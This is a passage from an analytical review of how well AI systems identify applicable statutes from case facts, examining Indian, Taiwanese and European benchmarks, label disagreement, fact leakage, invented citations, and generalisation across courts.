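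| Llama-3, fine-tuned on ILSIC | 29.66% | 14.99% | 13.94% |

Some of the drop is unavoidable because the expert's list is longer. A system that names 2.40 statutes per query, all of them correct, can find at most 44% of the expert's 5.46. But the drop is much larger for the fine-tuned models. Gemma-3 beats GPT-4.1 by about four points when scored against the dataset's labels, but trails it by eight when scored against the expert's. Fine-tuning probably taught Gemma-3 which statutes the forum's lawyers tend to name, and some of that knowledge didn't help it match the expert's list.

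Whether GPT-4.1 or fine-tuned Gemma-3 performs better depends on which of the three sets of labels is used, although Paul and colleagues say the models' relative performance was consistent across them. Fine-tuning did improve both Gemma-3 and Llama-3 on all three sets.

One expert can't settle which list is better. The lawyers may have left out relevant statutes because they were replying on a forum and only needed to tell someone what to do next. Or the expert may have included statutes with only a remote connection to the problem. The queries in ILSIC also range from family law to taxation, and few lawyers know all those fields well. One expert's list can't show how much two careful lawyers would disagree, so a sound evaluation needs several experts to label the same queries. If two experts' lists also overlapped by only about a third, much of what looks like model error would be ordinary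 legal disagreement.

### Facts that contain part of the answer

The descriptions of facts are also imperfect. The classifier that extracted them for ILSI had an F1 of 0.839, so it will have let through some of the arguments and rulings. ILSIC also includes court cases, whose facts Paul and colleagues extracted with a different program, and one of their examples still contains material other than facts.

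The example is an insurance claim after a road accident. The extracted "facts" include the insurer's defence, a consumer forum's order for the insurer to pay up to 75% of the repair costs, and the insurer's appeal. The program masked the statutes, but the text still shows that the police registered the offence under four sections of a single Act. A system could use this to guess how many sections to name and to infer that they probably come from the penal code.

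Judges write up the facts after hearing the case and usually after deciding it, a problem that better extraction would not solve. They can leave out details that turned out not to matter and describe the rest in terms that support the ruling. In 2023, Medvedeva and McBride argued that relatively few studies of legal judgment prediction really predict future judgments. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) similarly criticizes studies that "predict" a verdict from a text that includes it.

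In *Legal Fact Prediction*, Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024) build on Medvedeva and McBride's argument. They point out that the judge usually settles the facts only when reaching a judgment, so the parties can't give those facts to a system beforehand. To measure the effect of lacking those facts, they tested several language models on 657 Chinese civil cases, asking whether the court would support each claim fully, partly or not at all. GPT-4o was right 55.77% of the time with the judge's facts and 50.67% with only the evidence the parties submitted.

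The gap was about 11 points when the defendant had submitted no evidence, but only about one point when both sides had. The test may understate the effect of the judge's hindsight, because Liu and colleagues took the lists of evidence from the judgments too. A fairer test would use documents written before the decision. Medvedeva and others tried this with Strasbourg cases in 2021 and found that performance dropped.

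Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, looked for phrases that reveal the result of a case. They predicted whether claims at the UK Employment Tribunal would succeed, using a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts. The prompt that produced the summaries was designed to leave out the result, but at least one of two legal experts found clues to the result in 25.6% of the 1,128 test claims.

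Their best simple model used 5,000 three-word phrases, and DeepSeek, a language model, classified 200 of these as giving away the result. One was "claimant failed to". The researchers then varied which phrases the model could use:

| Phrases available to the model | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 suspect phrases | 56.07 |
| All in training, but the 200 removed from the test cases | 60.85 |
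| The 200 removed from both training and test cases | 61.62 |

Two law PhD students given the same information scored about 51, lower than the model scored using the suspect phrases alone. But the model did almost as well without those phrases, so Watson and colleagues concluded that judgments are still usable as training data if researchers check them for such clues.

That conclusion depends on DeepSeek having found the right phrases, which is doubtful. On a sample of 30, it agreed with a law professor only 53% of the time about whether a phrase revealed the result. The two human reviewers agreed 73% of the time. One of the suspect phrases, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the name of a common claim about unpaid wages, which a claimant would know from the start. Other phrases that do reveal the result may have stayed in.

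These studies predicted who would win, and the effect on statute identification could be larger or smaller. One reason to expect a large effect is that judges often describe events in the statute's own words. In a Bengaluru murder case published on Indian Kanoon, a website of Indian judgments, the account of the prosecution's case says that six accused had a "common intention to murder", "formed an unlawful assembly" and "restrained" their victims. Those words point almost directly to sections 34, 302, 143 and 341. A person reporting the same attack to the police would more likely say that six men blocked the road and one of them had a blade.

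### What the Bhimanna facts support

Rioting is the clearest problem with the Bhimanna labels. Under the IPC, it requires force or violence by an unlawful assembly, which needs at least five people. Three attackers appear in the facts, and Chauhan refers to three accused throughout his account. A court can convict fewer than five people of rioting if it finds that others took part, but nothing in the facts suggests there were others. In the Bengaluru case, the police charged six people, so rioting was at least possible.

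A system that applied the law correctly to the Bhimanna facts would therefore leave out section 147, and PROSLEX would count the omission as an error. PROSLEX would give credit for including the section, even if the system included it only because group attacks in its training cases often came with it. The experts may have relied on the FIR, but Chauhan does not explain why the police listed rioting there or why the charge-sheet left it out.

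The facts better support section 506, criminal intimidation, which was also one of the seven sections the PROSLEX experts could choose. The attackers threatened Bheemanna's wife and mother, and then two relatives who approached. The experts did not mark this section, and neither the FIR nor the charge-sheet included it. If a system named section 506, its prediction would be counted as a false positive even though there is a good legal argument for it.

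Whether the killing was murder is harder to infer. The axe blows to the head support a charge of murder. According to SupremeToday's summary, however, the Supreme Court found no intention to kill, because the attack was unplanned and stopped once Bheemanna fell. (Section 304 Part I also covers an attacker who intends an injury likely to cause death.) Bheemanna's widow testified that the attack stopped, but Chauhan reports her testimony several paragraphs after the facts. A system that received only the facts would have to choose between sections 302 and 304 without her testimony.

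The facts also do not show who struck the fatal blows. The trial judge held Bhimanna alone responsible for the death, but only after hearing medical evidence about 12 injuries. Even a system that worked out who was responsible could not record it in the usual format, which allows one list of sections per case without matching sections to defendants.

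## The kinds of error and how often they occur

A system that identifies statutes can make six kinds of error. It can miss a section that applies or add one that does not. It can confuse two sections with similar wording, which usually produces both a missed section and an extra one. A language model can also cite a section that does not exist. The last two errors may not affect the system's score. It can name the right section for the wrong reason, or change its answer when a party's name, sex or religion changes in a way that makes no legal difference. Researchers have good counts of missed and extra sections, but little evidence on wrong reasons and even less on the effect of a party's identity.

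### Missed and extra statutes

The police made both of these errors in the Bhimanna case, when they put rioting in the FIR and left the sections on causing hurt out of the charge-sheet. The share of correct sections that a system misses is 100% minus its recall, and the share of its answers that are incorrect is 100% minus its precision.

Developers can trade one error for the other. *Explainable Statute Prediction* reports two versions of logistic regression, the simple word-counting method, on the ILSI cases. The balanced version gives extra weight to rare sections, and the plain version does not. An average test case has 3.9 correct sections by that paper's count, so the published rates work out per case as follows:

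| System | Precision | Recall | Correct sections found | Missed | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, plain | 74.5% | 21.0% | 0.8 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| Logistic regression, balanced | 30.1% | 66.4% | 2.6 | 1.3 | 6.0 |
| AoS | 45.2% | 52.5% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

The plain version predicts about one section per case, usually correctly. The balanced version finds three times as many correct sections but also predicts six wrong ones per case. Its micro F1 is higher (41.4% against 32.8%), but that doesn't make it the better tool for someone who won't check the list.

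With a language model, a small change to the prompt can have a similar effect. In 2023, Vats and colleagues gave text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, the texts of the candidate statutes and the facts of 45 Indian Supreme Court cases. The model found most of the right statutes but also named many wrong ones, with a macro recall of 79.0% and a macro precision of 16.3%. When the prompt also asked for an explanation of each choice, recall fell to 40.0% and precision rose to 27.9%. F1 rose only from 25.9% to 28.1%, although the two sets of answers would be very different to work with. The model also did worse on statutes that came late in the list it received. The test was small and the model is long out of date, but it is still worth checking whether the order of the list affects newer models.

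Error rates are worse for questions from the public. On the ILSIC-Lay benchmark, which covers 567 statutes (569 elsewhere in the paper), Paul and colleagues' best micro F1 was 34.23%, from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with two similar questions and their answers in the prompt. By the dataset's labels, about two-thirds of the statutes it named were wrong (33.1% precision), and it missed about two-thirds of the right ones (35.4% recall). Without the two examples, it named more statutes, which raised recall to 40.9% but lowered precision to 25.8%. Keyword search had a micro F1 of only 3.8%, presumably because laypeople rarely use the words of the statute.

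Some of these errors are debatable. In one question, residents complain that a retired army officer is "teasing society members, children, and women" and that the police have done nothing. The forum's lawyers named section 156 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, under which a magistrate can order the police to investigate. Google's Gemma-3 returned IPC sections 354, 355 and 356, which all concern assault or criminal force. Paul and colleagues judged all three inapplicable because the complaint describes verbal harassment.

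Section 356 is plainly wrong because it covers assault during an attempted theft. Section 354, on assaulting a woman to outrage her modesty, is closer, because "teasing" in Indian English often means sexual harassment and may include touching. The lawyers were telling the residents what to do next, while Gemma-3 was searching for the offence. The score counts one missed section and three extra ones regardless of these differences.

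### Rare statutes, and a common one

Models most often miss statutes that are rarely cited. Paul and colleagues sorted the statutes in ILSIC-Lay into ten groups, from most to least cited, and scored the models on each group separately. Scores fell as the statutes became rarer for every model they plotted, except for a jump in the eighth group. They attribute the jump to that group's statutes belonging mostly to common fields of law.

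Performance drops more on rare statutes for some models than for others. After fine-tuning on the forum questions, Gemma-3 had a micro F1 of 33.2%, almost the same as GPT-4.1's. Its macro F1, which gives rare and common statutes equal weight, was 10.0%, compared with 14.8% for GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning seems to have helped Gemma-3 mainly with common statutes.

Eight statutes in the test set never appeared in training. On the 41 questions that cite them, GPT-4.1 found 37% of the correct answers with no examples in the prompt, while Gemma-3 found 17% before fine-tuning and 5% afterwards. These are pooled figures; the macro averages in the same table are inconsistent with one another. With only 41 questions, the percentages could change a good deal if the test were repeated, but Gemma-3's fall from about seven correct answers to two suggests that fine-tuning on past cases can make a model worse at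 identifying statutes those cases omit.

The Indian criminal judgments show a weaker version of the same pattern. For AoS, *Explainable Statute Prediction* found a correlation of 0.47 between a section's F1 and the number of training cases that cite it. The square of 0.47 is 0.22, so the amount of training data accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation between sections. LeSICiN applies an extra penalty for missing a rare section to address this problem, but its macro F1 on the same dataset was still only 28.5%.

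The results on PROSLEX show that rarity isn't the whole explanation. Adhikary and colleagues fine-tuned InLegalBERT on the expert-marked cases and prompted several language models, including GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The language-model scores below come from chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| IPC section | Training documents | InLegalBERT | GPT-4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
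|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147, rioting | 214 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 201, destroying evidence | 214 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 302, murder | 193 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 376, rape | 105 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 420, cheating | 172 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| 498A, cruelty to a wife | 118 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 506, criminal intimidation | 116 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Criminal intimidation has by far the lowest InLegalBERT score, although it has about as many training documents as cruelty to a wife, which scores 0.91. Rape has the fewest documents but scores 0.87. Ordinary BERT, without legal training, scored 0.06 on intimidation and 0.81 on rape.

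One likely reason is that a charge of cheating usually concerns the whole story, while a threat is often a single sentence in a story about something else. The labels may also be incomplete. If the experts overlooked threats in other cases, as they did in Bhimanna, some of the models' extra predictions of this section are correct. Adhikary and colleagues publish only F1 for each section, so we can't tell whether the low score comes mainly from misses or from extra predictions.

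The per-section figures are also safer to rely on than the paper's printed averages, which do not match the means of the per-section scores. InLegalBERT's seven scores average 0.79, but its printed macro F1 is 0.82. The discrepancy affects the ranking of the language models. Adhikary and colleagues rank GPT-4 with chain-of-thought prompting as the best of them, at 0.75, but its seven scores average 0.73, while a DeepSeek model with worked examples in the prompt averages 0.75 (printed as 0.71).

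Prompting made an even larger difference in another of their tests. In "tree-of-thoughts" prompting, the model develops several lines of reasoning and a program drops the weak ones. GPT-4's F1 on cruelty to a wife was 0.86 with a single chain of reasoning and 0.01 with tree-of-thoughts prompting. Adhikary and colleagues suggest that the model interpreted the same statute differently in different branches. But GPT-4 scored 0.66 on that section with no examples and no special reasoning, so the near-zero score looks more like a fault in the search procedure or in the program that read the answers.

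### Close sections

In the ILSI case about the bank's minute book, the correct sections are 465, on forgery in general, and 471, on using a forged record. A system that predicted section 467, on forging wills and valuable securities, would have identified the right kind of crime, but the maximum sentence would be life instead of two years.

*Explainable Statute Prediction* compared vectors representing the texts of the 100 ILSI sections and found 67 pairs with a similarity above 0.75, where 1 means that the two vectors point the same way. Sections with several close neighbours tended to have low F1 scores. No pair among the ten Strasbourg articles had a similarity above 0.75.

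Similar wording is only a rough guide to what a lawyer would confuse, so for their 150-case test Paul and colleagues asked legal experts instead. The experts picked 30 easily confused pairs, covering 36 sections, and wrote a question or two to separate each pair. These are some of them, slightly reworded:

| Sections | Separating question |
|---|---|
| 392 (robbery) and 397 (robbery with an attempt to cause death) | Did the robbers use a deadly weapon? |
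| 392 (robbery) and 394 (causing hurt in robbery) | Did the victim suffer any injury? |
| 323 (causing hurt) and 307 (attempted murder) | Did the attacker intend death, or know the act could cause it? |
| 365 (kidnapping to confine) and 364 (kidnapping to murder) | Did the kidnapper intend to kill? |
| 307 (attempted murder) and 304 (culpable homicide) | Did the victim die? Was there a clear intention to kill? |

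The last pair of questions would rule out attempted murder for Bhimanna, but it doesn't settle whether section 304 or section 302 (murder) applies.

Without help, GPT-4o-mini had a macro F1 of 17.1% on these cases, and a version of Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 had 14.8%. Paul and colleagues then added the separating questions to the prompt and asked each model to answer them as well as name the sections. As with the statute texts, they used an earlier system's predictions to pick the relevant questions. GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 19.0%, but the Llama model's fell to 12.5%.

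The DeepSeek model fell behind even though it answered 77.7% of the questions about the facts correctly, compared with 72.7% for GPT-4o-mini, on 60 cases for which the researchers had marked the right answers by hand. Paul and colleagues conclude that it could not use its answers to work out which sections applied, and the figures fit that explanation. However, more than a fifth of its answers were wrong, and these will also have led it to the wrong sections fairly often.

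GPT-4o-mini achieved the best result, 30.2%, when given both the questions and the statute texts, but the researchers had used the correct answers to choose them. When they used the earlier system's predictions instead, the score fell to 18.6%, below the 21.8% that GPT-4o-mini reached with the statute texts alone.

These scores don't measure how often a model confuses the two statutes in a pair, because macro F1 counts all missed and wrongly added statutes. Paul and colleagues do not report that rate. The nearest available figure is the share of wrong answers to the separating questions, 22% to 27%, which covers two models that were far from the strongest even in 2025.

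### Statutes that do not exist

A language model can invent a section because it writes out its answer and can combine any number with any Act, unlike a classifier, which chooses from a fixed list. In one ILSIC question, a farmer in Haryana asks whether he has a right to use a path across his uncle's land, the only way to his plot. The forum's lawyers named four sections of the Indian Easements Act. Before fine-tuning, Gemma-3 answered with sections 13 and 125 of the Hindu Marriage Act.

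That Act has no section 125, and marriage law has nothing to do with the path. The Code of Criminal Procedure does have a well-known section 125, on maintenance for wives and children, so Gemma-3 may have attached that number to the wrong Act.

For the same question, the fine-tuned Gemma-3 gave two real provisions, section 13 of the Easements Act and section 145 of the Code of Criminal Procedure. The lawyers named neither, but section 13 covers rights of way that arise from necessity and could well apply if the two plots came from a division of family land. Paul and colleagues found invented statutes mainly when they prompted a model without fine-tuning it, and found none after fine-tuning. They do not say how often models invented statutes.

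Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *TW-LegalBench*, measured an error rate for Taiwanese criminal law. They gave language models the facts of 535 judgments, five from each of 107 categories of offence, and asked for the applicable provisions, the reasoning and the ruling. The models had no list of statutes to choose from. The published percentages add up to 100% for each model, so they appear to be percentages of the provisions the model cited.

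| Model | Correct | Non-existent | Real but inapplicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.7% | 24.1% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.9% | 12.3% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 15.5% | 81.8% |
| Llama-Taiwan 8B | 9.9% | 15.1% | 75.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.3% | 9.9% | 89.8% |

For the 12 models with published citation rates, between 9.9% and 28.3% of each model's citations were to provisions that do not exist. The model gpt-oss-120b cited the fewest nonexistent provisions, but it also almost never cited a correct one. Llama-Taiwan 8B, a small model trained largely on Taiwanese text, cited correct provisions most often, which Chen and colleagues attribute to memorised judgments.

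The share of correct citations is too low to be a believable measure of how often the model understood the offence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 82.6% of the criminal-law questions correctly in the same benchmark's multiple-choice test. On the judgments, about half of its predicted prison terms were within three months of the actual term. A model that misunderstood the offence in 19 cases out of 20 would be unlikely to do that.

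The scoring method probably explains much of the gap. The test gives rare offences as much weight as common ones. The program that extracted citations also recorded the article, paragraph, subparagraph and item, so a model that named the right article but the wrong paragraph may have received no credit. A real article with a non-existent paragraph may likewise have counted as an invention, so the 24.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is better read as an upper limit on how often it made up a whole article.

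Invented provisions are easy to catch because software can look up every citation in the official text. But most of the wrong citations in Taiwan would pass that check because they referred to real provisions that did not apply.

### The right statute for the wrong reason

One PROSLEX case concerns a disturbance at a hospital in May 1999. The accused man said that he went there with a woman's two sons, that an argument with the doctor led to a scuffle, and that he himself did nothing. The doctor reported that the man came at night leading "a bunch of hooligans" who assaulted the doctor and threatened other officers. GPT-4 and the legal experts both named section 147, rioting.

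For the rioting section, the experts relied on the doctor's report, which describes a group using force together. GPT-4 cited the passage about the scuffle, but a scuffle alone is not rioting. GPT-4 still gets full credit for the section, though the same reasoning might lead it to name rioting in a case with a scuffle and no mob.

Adhikary and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens by having experts rate 49 explanations from each model. A 4 meant the explanation fully supported the section the model had named, and a 0 meant it was irrelevant to that section or contradicted it.

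| Model | Rated 4 | Rated 1 to 3 | Rated 0 | Word overlap with experts' passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 47 | 2 | 0 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 2 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43 | 0 | 6 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38 | 1 | 10 | 0.21 |

On these ratings, faulty explanations range from about 4% for GPT-4 to 22% for Llama, though some of Llama's zeros were for giving no explanation. The last column suggests a bigger problem. It uses ROUGE-L, the same word-overlap score on which pairs of human experts averaged 0.79. Low overlap does not prove bad reasoning, because a model can give a good reason in other words or choose a different passage that also supports the section. Still, the ratings and the overlap scores rank the models in different orders.

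The ratings also have a gap. The experts judged whether the explanation supported the section the model had named, not whether that section applied to the case. A model could name the wrong section, quote a sentence that fit it and earn a 4. Some individual ratings are also odd, including the full marks for the land-compensation passage. A passage describing a man who drew a revolver and threatened to kill someone unless he withdrew a complaint got only 2 as a reason for naming criminal intimidation, although it is close to a textbook example.

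Vats and colleagues report an older, much lower rating. A senior legal expert gave text-davinci-003's explanations an average of 4.27 out of 10 on 13 cases. Newer models probably explain their choices better, but the ratings used different scales, cases and raters, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

A good explanation may also have little to do with how the system reached its answer. AoS presents the sentences it weighted most heavily as its reasons. *Explainable Statute Prediction* describes a dispute over this practice. Jain and Wallace found that very different weights can produce the same prediction, and argued that the weights therefore explain little. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the weights can be one valid explanation without being the only one. The same doubt applies to a language model's written reasons, and an expert cannot resolve it by reading only the explanation.

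### Answers that change with a party's identity

The direct test for this error is to change only a party's name, sex or religion in the facts and check whether the list of sections changes, which it should not for murder or theft.

Some statutes depend on identity, so the test needs care. Section 498A protects a married woman from her husband and his relatives, and a system should drop it if the sexes are reversed. Indian marriage law also differs by religion. ILSIC's two-example prompt has a field for the asker's religion, which is reasonable because 335 of the 836 test questions are about family law. Changing the religion should change the answer to many questions about divorce, but not to one about a stolen motorcycle.

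Vats and colleagues looked for bias in 2023 and reported three findings on statute prediction. Text-davinci-003 did worse on cases involving statutes specific to a gender or religion. Its explanations used 2.62 male words for every female one, against 1.80 in explanations by human annotators. A measure of how unevenly a system performs across groups was also worse for women. (For predicting who wins the case, it was worse for Muslims.)

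These findings justify a closer look, but they don't show how often this error occurs, because none of the three comparisons changes the party while keeping the facts the same. The lower scores might mean only that the statutes concerned are harder or rarer. They are not always hard, since InLegalBERT scored 0.87 on rape and 0.91 on cruelty to a wife in PROSLEX. The imbalance in male and female words is in the model's explanations, and could arise simply because they focus on the accused, who are mostly men.

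Some developers hide names to try to prevent the problem. Paul and colleagues masked named entities in the ILSIC questions to keep models from learning biases, but kept place names because the law can vary by state. Masking stops a model from inferring religion or caste from a surname, but it leaves words such as "wife", "temple" and "mosque", and the facts would often make no sense without them.

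### Seven sections and several hundred

The gap between InLegalBERT's 0.94 on cheating and GPT-4.1's 34% on questions from the public shrinks when all results are reported as macro F1 alongside the number of candidates. For PROSLEX, the table uses the mean of the seven section scores.

| Test | Candidate statutes | System | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROSLEX | 7 | InLegalBERT | 0.79 |
| Strasbourg, articles alleged | 10 | AoS | 0.76 |
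| ILSI | 100 | AoS | 0.36 |
| ILSIC-Lay | 567 | GPT-4.1 | 0.15 |

The two middle rows are the most informative because they report the same method. AoS's score falls by more than half from the 10 Strasbourg articles to the 100 Indian sections. Balanced logistic regression falls almost as far, from 0.70 to 0.33. *Explainable Statute Prediction* gives three reasons: there are more provisions to choose from, many Indian sections resemble each other, and their texts are shorter (45 words on average, against 138 for the articles), which leaves less to compare with the facts.

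PROSLEX avoids most of these difficulties by design. Adhikary and colleagues wanted sections with many cases and a distinct meaning, so they included section 302 (murder) and left out section 304 (culpable homicide), the section closest to it in meaning. A system tested on PROSLEX therefore cannot confuse the two offences, and it cannot give section 304 Part I, the answer the Supreme Court reached in Bhimanna.

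The same system could even produce both kinds of score. Suppose that it has an F1 of 0.9 on each of seven distinct, common sections and 0.25 on each of the other 93 in a list of 100. Its macro F1 over the whole list is

$$\frac{7 \times 0.9 + 93 \times 0.25}{100} \approx 0.30.$$

A vendor who tested only the seven statutes could truthfully advertise a score of 0.9, but a police officer choosing from the whole code would also encounter the other 93.

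The models behind these figures are all older than the flagships of late 2026. The newest, GPT-5.2, dates from December 2025 and was included only in the Taiwanese test. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini are older, and InLegalBERT is a small classifier from 2022. A current model would probably invent fewer sections and distinguish similar ones more reliably, though only testing would show by how much. On ILSIC-Lay, better models' scores will also be limited by the labels, which often disagreed with the hired expert's lists.

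## Whether a system works in another court

Most of the trained systems so far were tested on cases from the same courts as their training cases, an advantage they would lose in a new place. A system trained on High Court judgments may be used in a district court in another state, or in a police station, where the cases differ from its training data. Researchers call this difference distribution shift.

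Researchers can test a system court by court in two ways. They can train it on cases from several courts and score it on cases from one of those courts, which gives a per-court score. Or they can leave one court out of training entirely and test the system on that court, which is a held-out court test. Only the held-out test shows how a system would do in a court that is new to it.

### How courts differ

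In the LeSICiN paper, Paul and colleagues give writing style as the reason for testing a system across courts. Courts also differ in the mix of cases they hear, in the sections that police charge and judges cite, and in how researchers turned their judgments into data. Any of these differences can lower a system's score even if the judges write alike.

Style varies between judges. Rosenthal and Yoon (2011), in *Detecting Multiple Authorship of United States Supreme Court Legal Decisions*, studied majority opinions from 1991 to 2009. They counted 63 common words, such as "also", "than" and "which", whose frequency should depend little on the subject of the case. Using only these counts, simple programs could tell nearly 90% of the time which of two justices had written an opinion. Some justices were also less consistent than others. Antonin Scalia scored 3.13 and Anthony Kennedy 4.12 on a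 measure that would be about 1 for a justice who used the words at the same rate in every opinion. Rosenthal and Yoon take this as a sign that Kennedy relied more on his law clerks.

Their study compares judges within one court, and it covers whole opinions rather than statements of fact. It also doesn't show that style would mislead a statute classifier, since how often a judge writes "which" has no bearing on whether a murder charge applies. Differences in length are more likely to cause errors. The InLegalBERT classifier keeps only the first 128 sentences of a case, so it would lose more of the facts in a court whose judges write at length. Among the American justices, John Paul Stevens averaged 5,996 words per opinion and William Rehnquist 3,743.

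A court's mix of cases depends on what it has the power to hear and on what happens in its area. Even courts that hear the same kind of dispute can differ in their results. *The Judge Variable* lists 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on where a child should live after the parents separate. The Paris court chose the father's home in 16.3% of its rulings, and the Caen court in 25.5%. The same Civil Code applies in both cities, so the gap comes from differences in the families or the judges. Whatever the cause, a system trained on Caen's rulings would learn the wrong frequencies for Paris.

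The reference labels depend on local charging and citing practice. Suppose two courts hear the same kind of case, in which two brothers insult a man, hit him and then stab him to death. Judges in one court begin by listing every section in the FIR, say 302, 34, 323 and 504. Judges in the other cite only sections 302 and 34, which remained at trial. A system trained on the first court's judgments would name all four sections and have a precision of 50% in the second court, even though the facts and the law are the same. It is hard to judge from ILSI how much Indian courts differ in this respect, because the published average of 3.78 sections per case covers all its courts together.

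*The Judge Variable* gives some evidence that judges' habits can matter a great deal. Models trained on one French judge's past custody rulings predicted that judge's later rulings with an F1 of up to 92.85%. A model trained on many judges scored 82.63%, despite having 20 to 100 times as many examples. The single-judge models did not transfer to other judges. But 92.85% is the best result among many single-judge models, and custody is an extreme case. It was selected for the study because French law lists what a judge may consider without ranking it. Judges have much less freedom when they identify the statute that applies to a
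 crime such as a stabbing.

Differences in document preparation are easy to miss because they arise before anyone trains a model. The program that extracted the facts for ILSI may work better on courts that set the facts out separately than on courts that mix them with argument. The case about the bank's minute book, as printed in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, shows how imperfect the preparation can be. Its "facts" end with part of the ruling, "Both the contentions raised by counsel for the appellants fail". They name a section of a state law on co-operative societies, but describe the criminal complaint only as "charging the President and Secretary of the Bank with committing offence", where the section numbers have presumably been lost. The complainant's name remains, although Paul and colleagues describe masking names in the dataset.

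A system can learn to use such remnants. It would then do worse on another court's documents if they had been cleaned more thoroughly, and the drop would look as if the system could not handle that court's cases.

### The same system, a rarer section

The effect of case mix is easy to calculate. Suppose that a system finds 80% of the cases in which a section applies, so its recall for that section is 0.8. It also names the section wrongly in 5% of the cases in which it does not apply. If $r$ is the recall, $a$ the false-alarm rate and $p$ the share of cases in which the section applies, then

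$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + a(1-p)}.$$

These are the results for 1,000 cases in each of three courts:

| Section applies in | Correctly named | Wrongly named | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of cases | 240 | 35 | 87% | 0.83 |
| 10% of cases | 80 | 45 | 64% | 0.71 |
| 2% of cases | 16 | 49 | 25% | 0.38 |

When the share falls from 10% to 2%, false alarms barely increase, but there are far fewer correct suggestions. With the same software, about one in three suggestions of this section would be wrong in the second court, compared with three in four in the third.

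Raising the threshold would improve precision. To return to 64% in the third court while keeping all 16 correct answers, the system could produce at most nine false alarms in 980 cases, a rate of 0.9% instead of 5%. In practice, a higher threshold would also remove some of those correct answers.

The calculation assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate are the same in every court, but they may well differ. Murder cases on a bail application can read very differently from murder cases on appeal, and a system might recognise one kind more easily. Still, the example shows that a lower F1 in one court is weak evidence that the system performs worse on that court's texts. Comparing the recall and false-alarm rate for each section across the two courts is a better test.

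### LeSICiN in seven Indian courts

ILSI contains cases from the Supreme Court and the High Courts of Allahabad, Bombay, Calcutta, Delhi, Madhya Pradesh and Madras. Paul and colleagues scored LeSICiN separately on each court's cases and compared it with DPAM, its closest competitor overall, and DEAL, a simpler system that also uses the citation network. LeSICiN had the highest macro F1 in all seven courts. They concluded that this showed its "generalizability over writing styles". They published these scores only in a chart without printed values, so the gaps between courts are known only roughly.

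The conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The seven courts write in noticeably different styles.
2. LeSICiN scores higher than DPAM and DEAL on each court's cases.
3. LeSICiN had no chance to learn each court's style during training.
4. A system that beats its competitors in every court must itself perform well in every court.

The test provides direct evidence only that LeSICiN outperforms the two competitors. It is plausible that the courts differ in style, but Paul and colleagues write only that styles "may vary significantly" and do not measure them.

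LeSICiN was almost certainly trained on cases from all seven courts. The LeSICiN paper divides the 66,090 cases into training, validation and test sets, keeping the share of each statute section about the same in all three, and describes no step that holds out a court. With so many cases, a split of this kind will put cases from every court into the training set and into the validation set, which was used to set LeSICiN's threshold. The chart's per-court scores therefore don't measure how well a system works in a court it wasn't trained on.

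Balancing the sections also means that the test mostly doesn't measure how the system handles a different mix of cases. If section 420 appears in 10% of the training cases, it will appear in about 10% of the test cases, but its share could be different in a court that starts using the system later.

Beating competitors in a new court also doesn't show that a system holds up there. If, for example, LeSICiN scored 35% in one court and 15% in another, while DPAM scored 30% and 10%, LeSICiN would beat DPAM in both courts but still lose more than half its score between them. Testing that requires comparing a system's score in the new court with its own score in a familiar one.

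The chart does support the narrower conclusion that LeSICiN's lead over DPAM and DEAL did not come from just one or two of the seven courts. That would help someone choosing among the three systems for cases from those courts.

ILSI could support a test on a held-out court. Paul and colleagues evidently knew which court each case came from, so they could have trained LeSICiN on six courts, tested it on the seventh, and repeated this for each court. The Supreme Court would need some care because it hears appeals from the High Courts. The same killing or fraud could be in the training data through a High Court judgment and in the test data through the appeal.

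Even a good result would cover only higher courts that write in English. Trial judges in the district courts frame the charges, and most district courts in northern India work in Hindi.

### Tests that come close

A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no test of statute identification on a court absent from the training data, though it may have missed one. Two projects come close to such a test, one in its task and the other in its design.

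*FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022) tested whether legal language models perform equally well for different groups of cases. It used cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the supreme courts of the United States and Switzerland, and Chinese criminal courts. The task closest to statute identification was predicting which articles the European Court of Human Rights found violated. For this task, the paper compared cases against Central and Eastern European states with cases against all other states. For China, it compared seven regions on a different task, predicting how severe the prison sentence was.

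They found clear gaps between groups in many of these comparisons. But they split the cases by date rather than by place, so the results also reflect changes over time, and both groups of Strasbourg states appear in the training data. The results are therefore equivalent to per-court scores.

Chalkidis and colleagues also tried several training methods intended to reduce the gaps, but none did so consistently. One of them, Group DRO, gives more weight to groups on which the model is doing badly. It can't do that for a new court, which has no cases in the training data. Another, V-REx, penalises a model for doing better on some training groups than on others. Its designers hypothesised that the differences between those groups resemble those the model will meet later. Testing on a court left out of training is the obvious way to check that hypothesis for courts.

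Exploration Lab's *Bail Prediction (BAIL)* has the right design for testing this, although it concerns bail rather than statutes. It describes a collection of Hindi documents from district courts, in which the task is to predict whether the judge granted bail. The data is divided in two ways. In one, every district appears in the training, validation and test sets. In the other, the validation and test sets contain only districts absent from training. Running the same model on both would give an estimate of how much worse it performs in an unfamiliar district.

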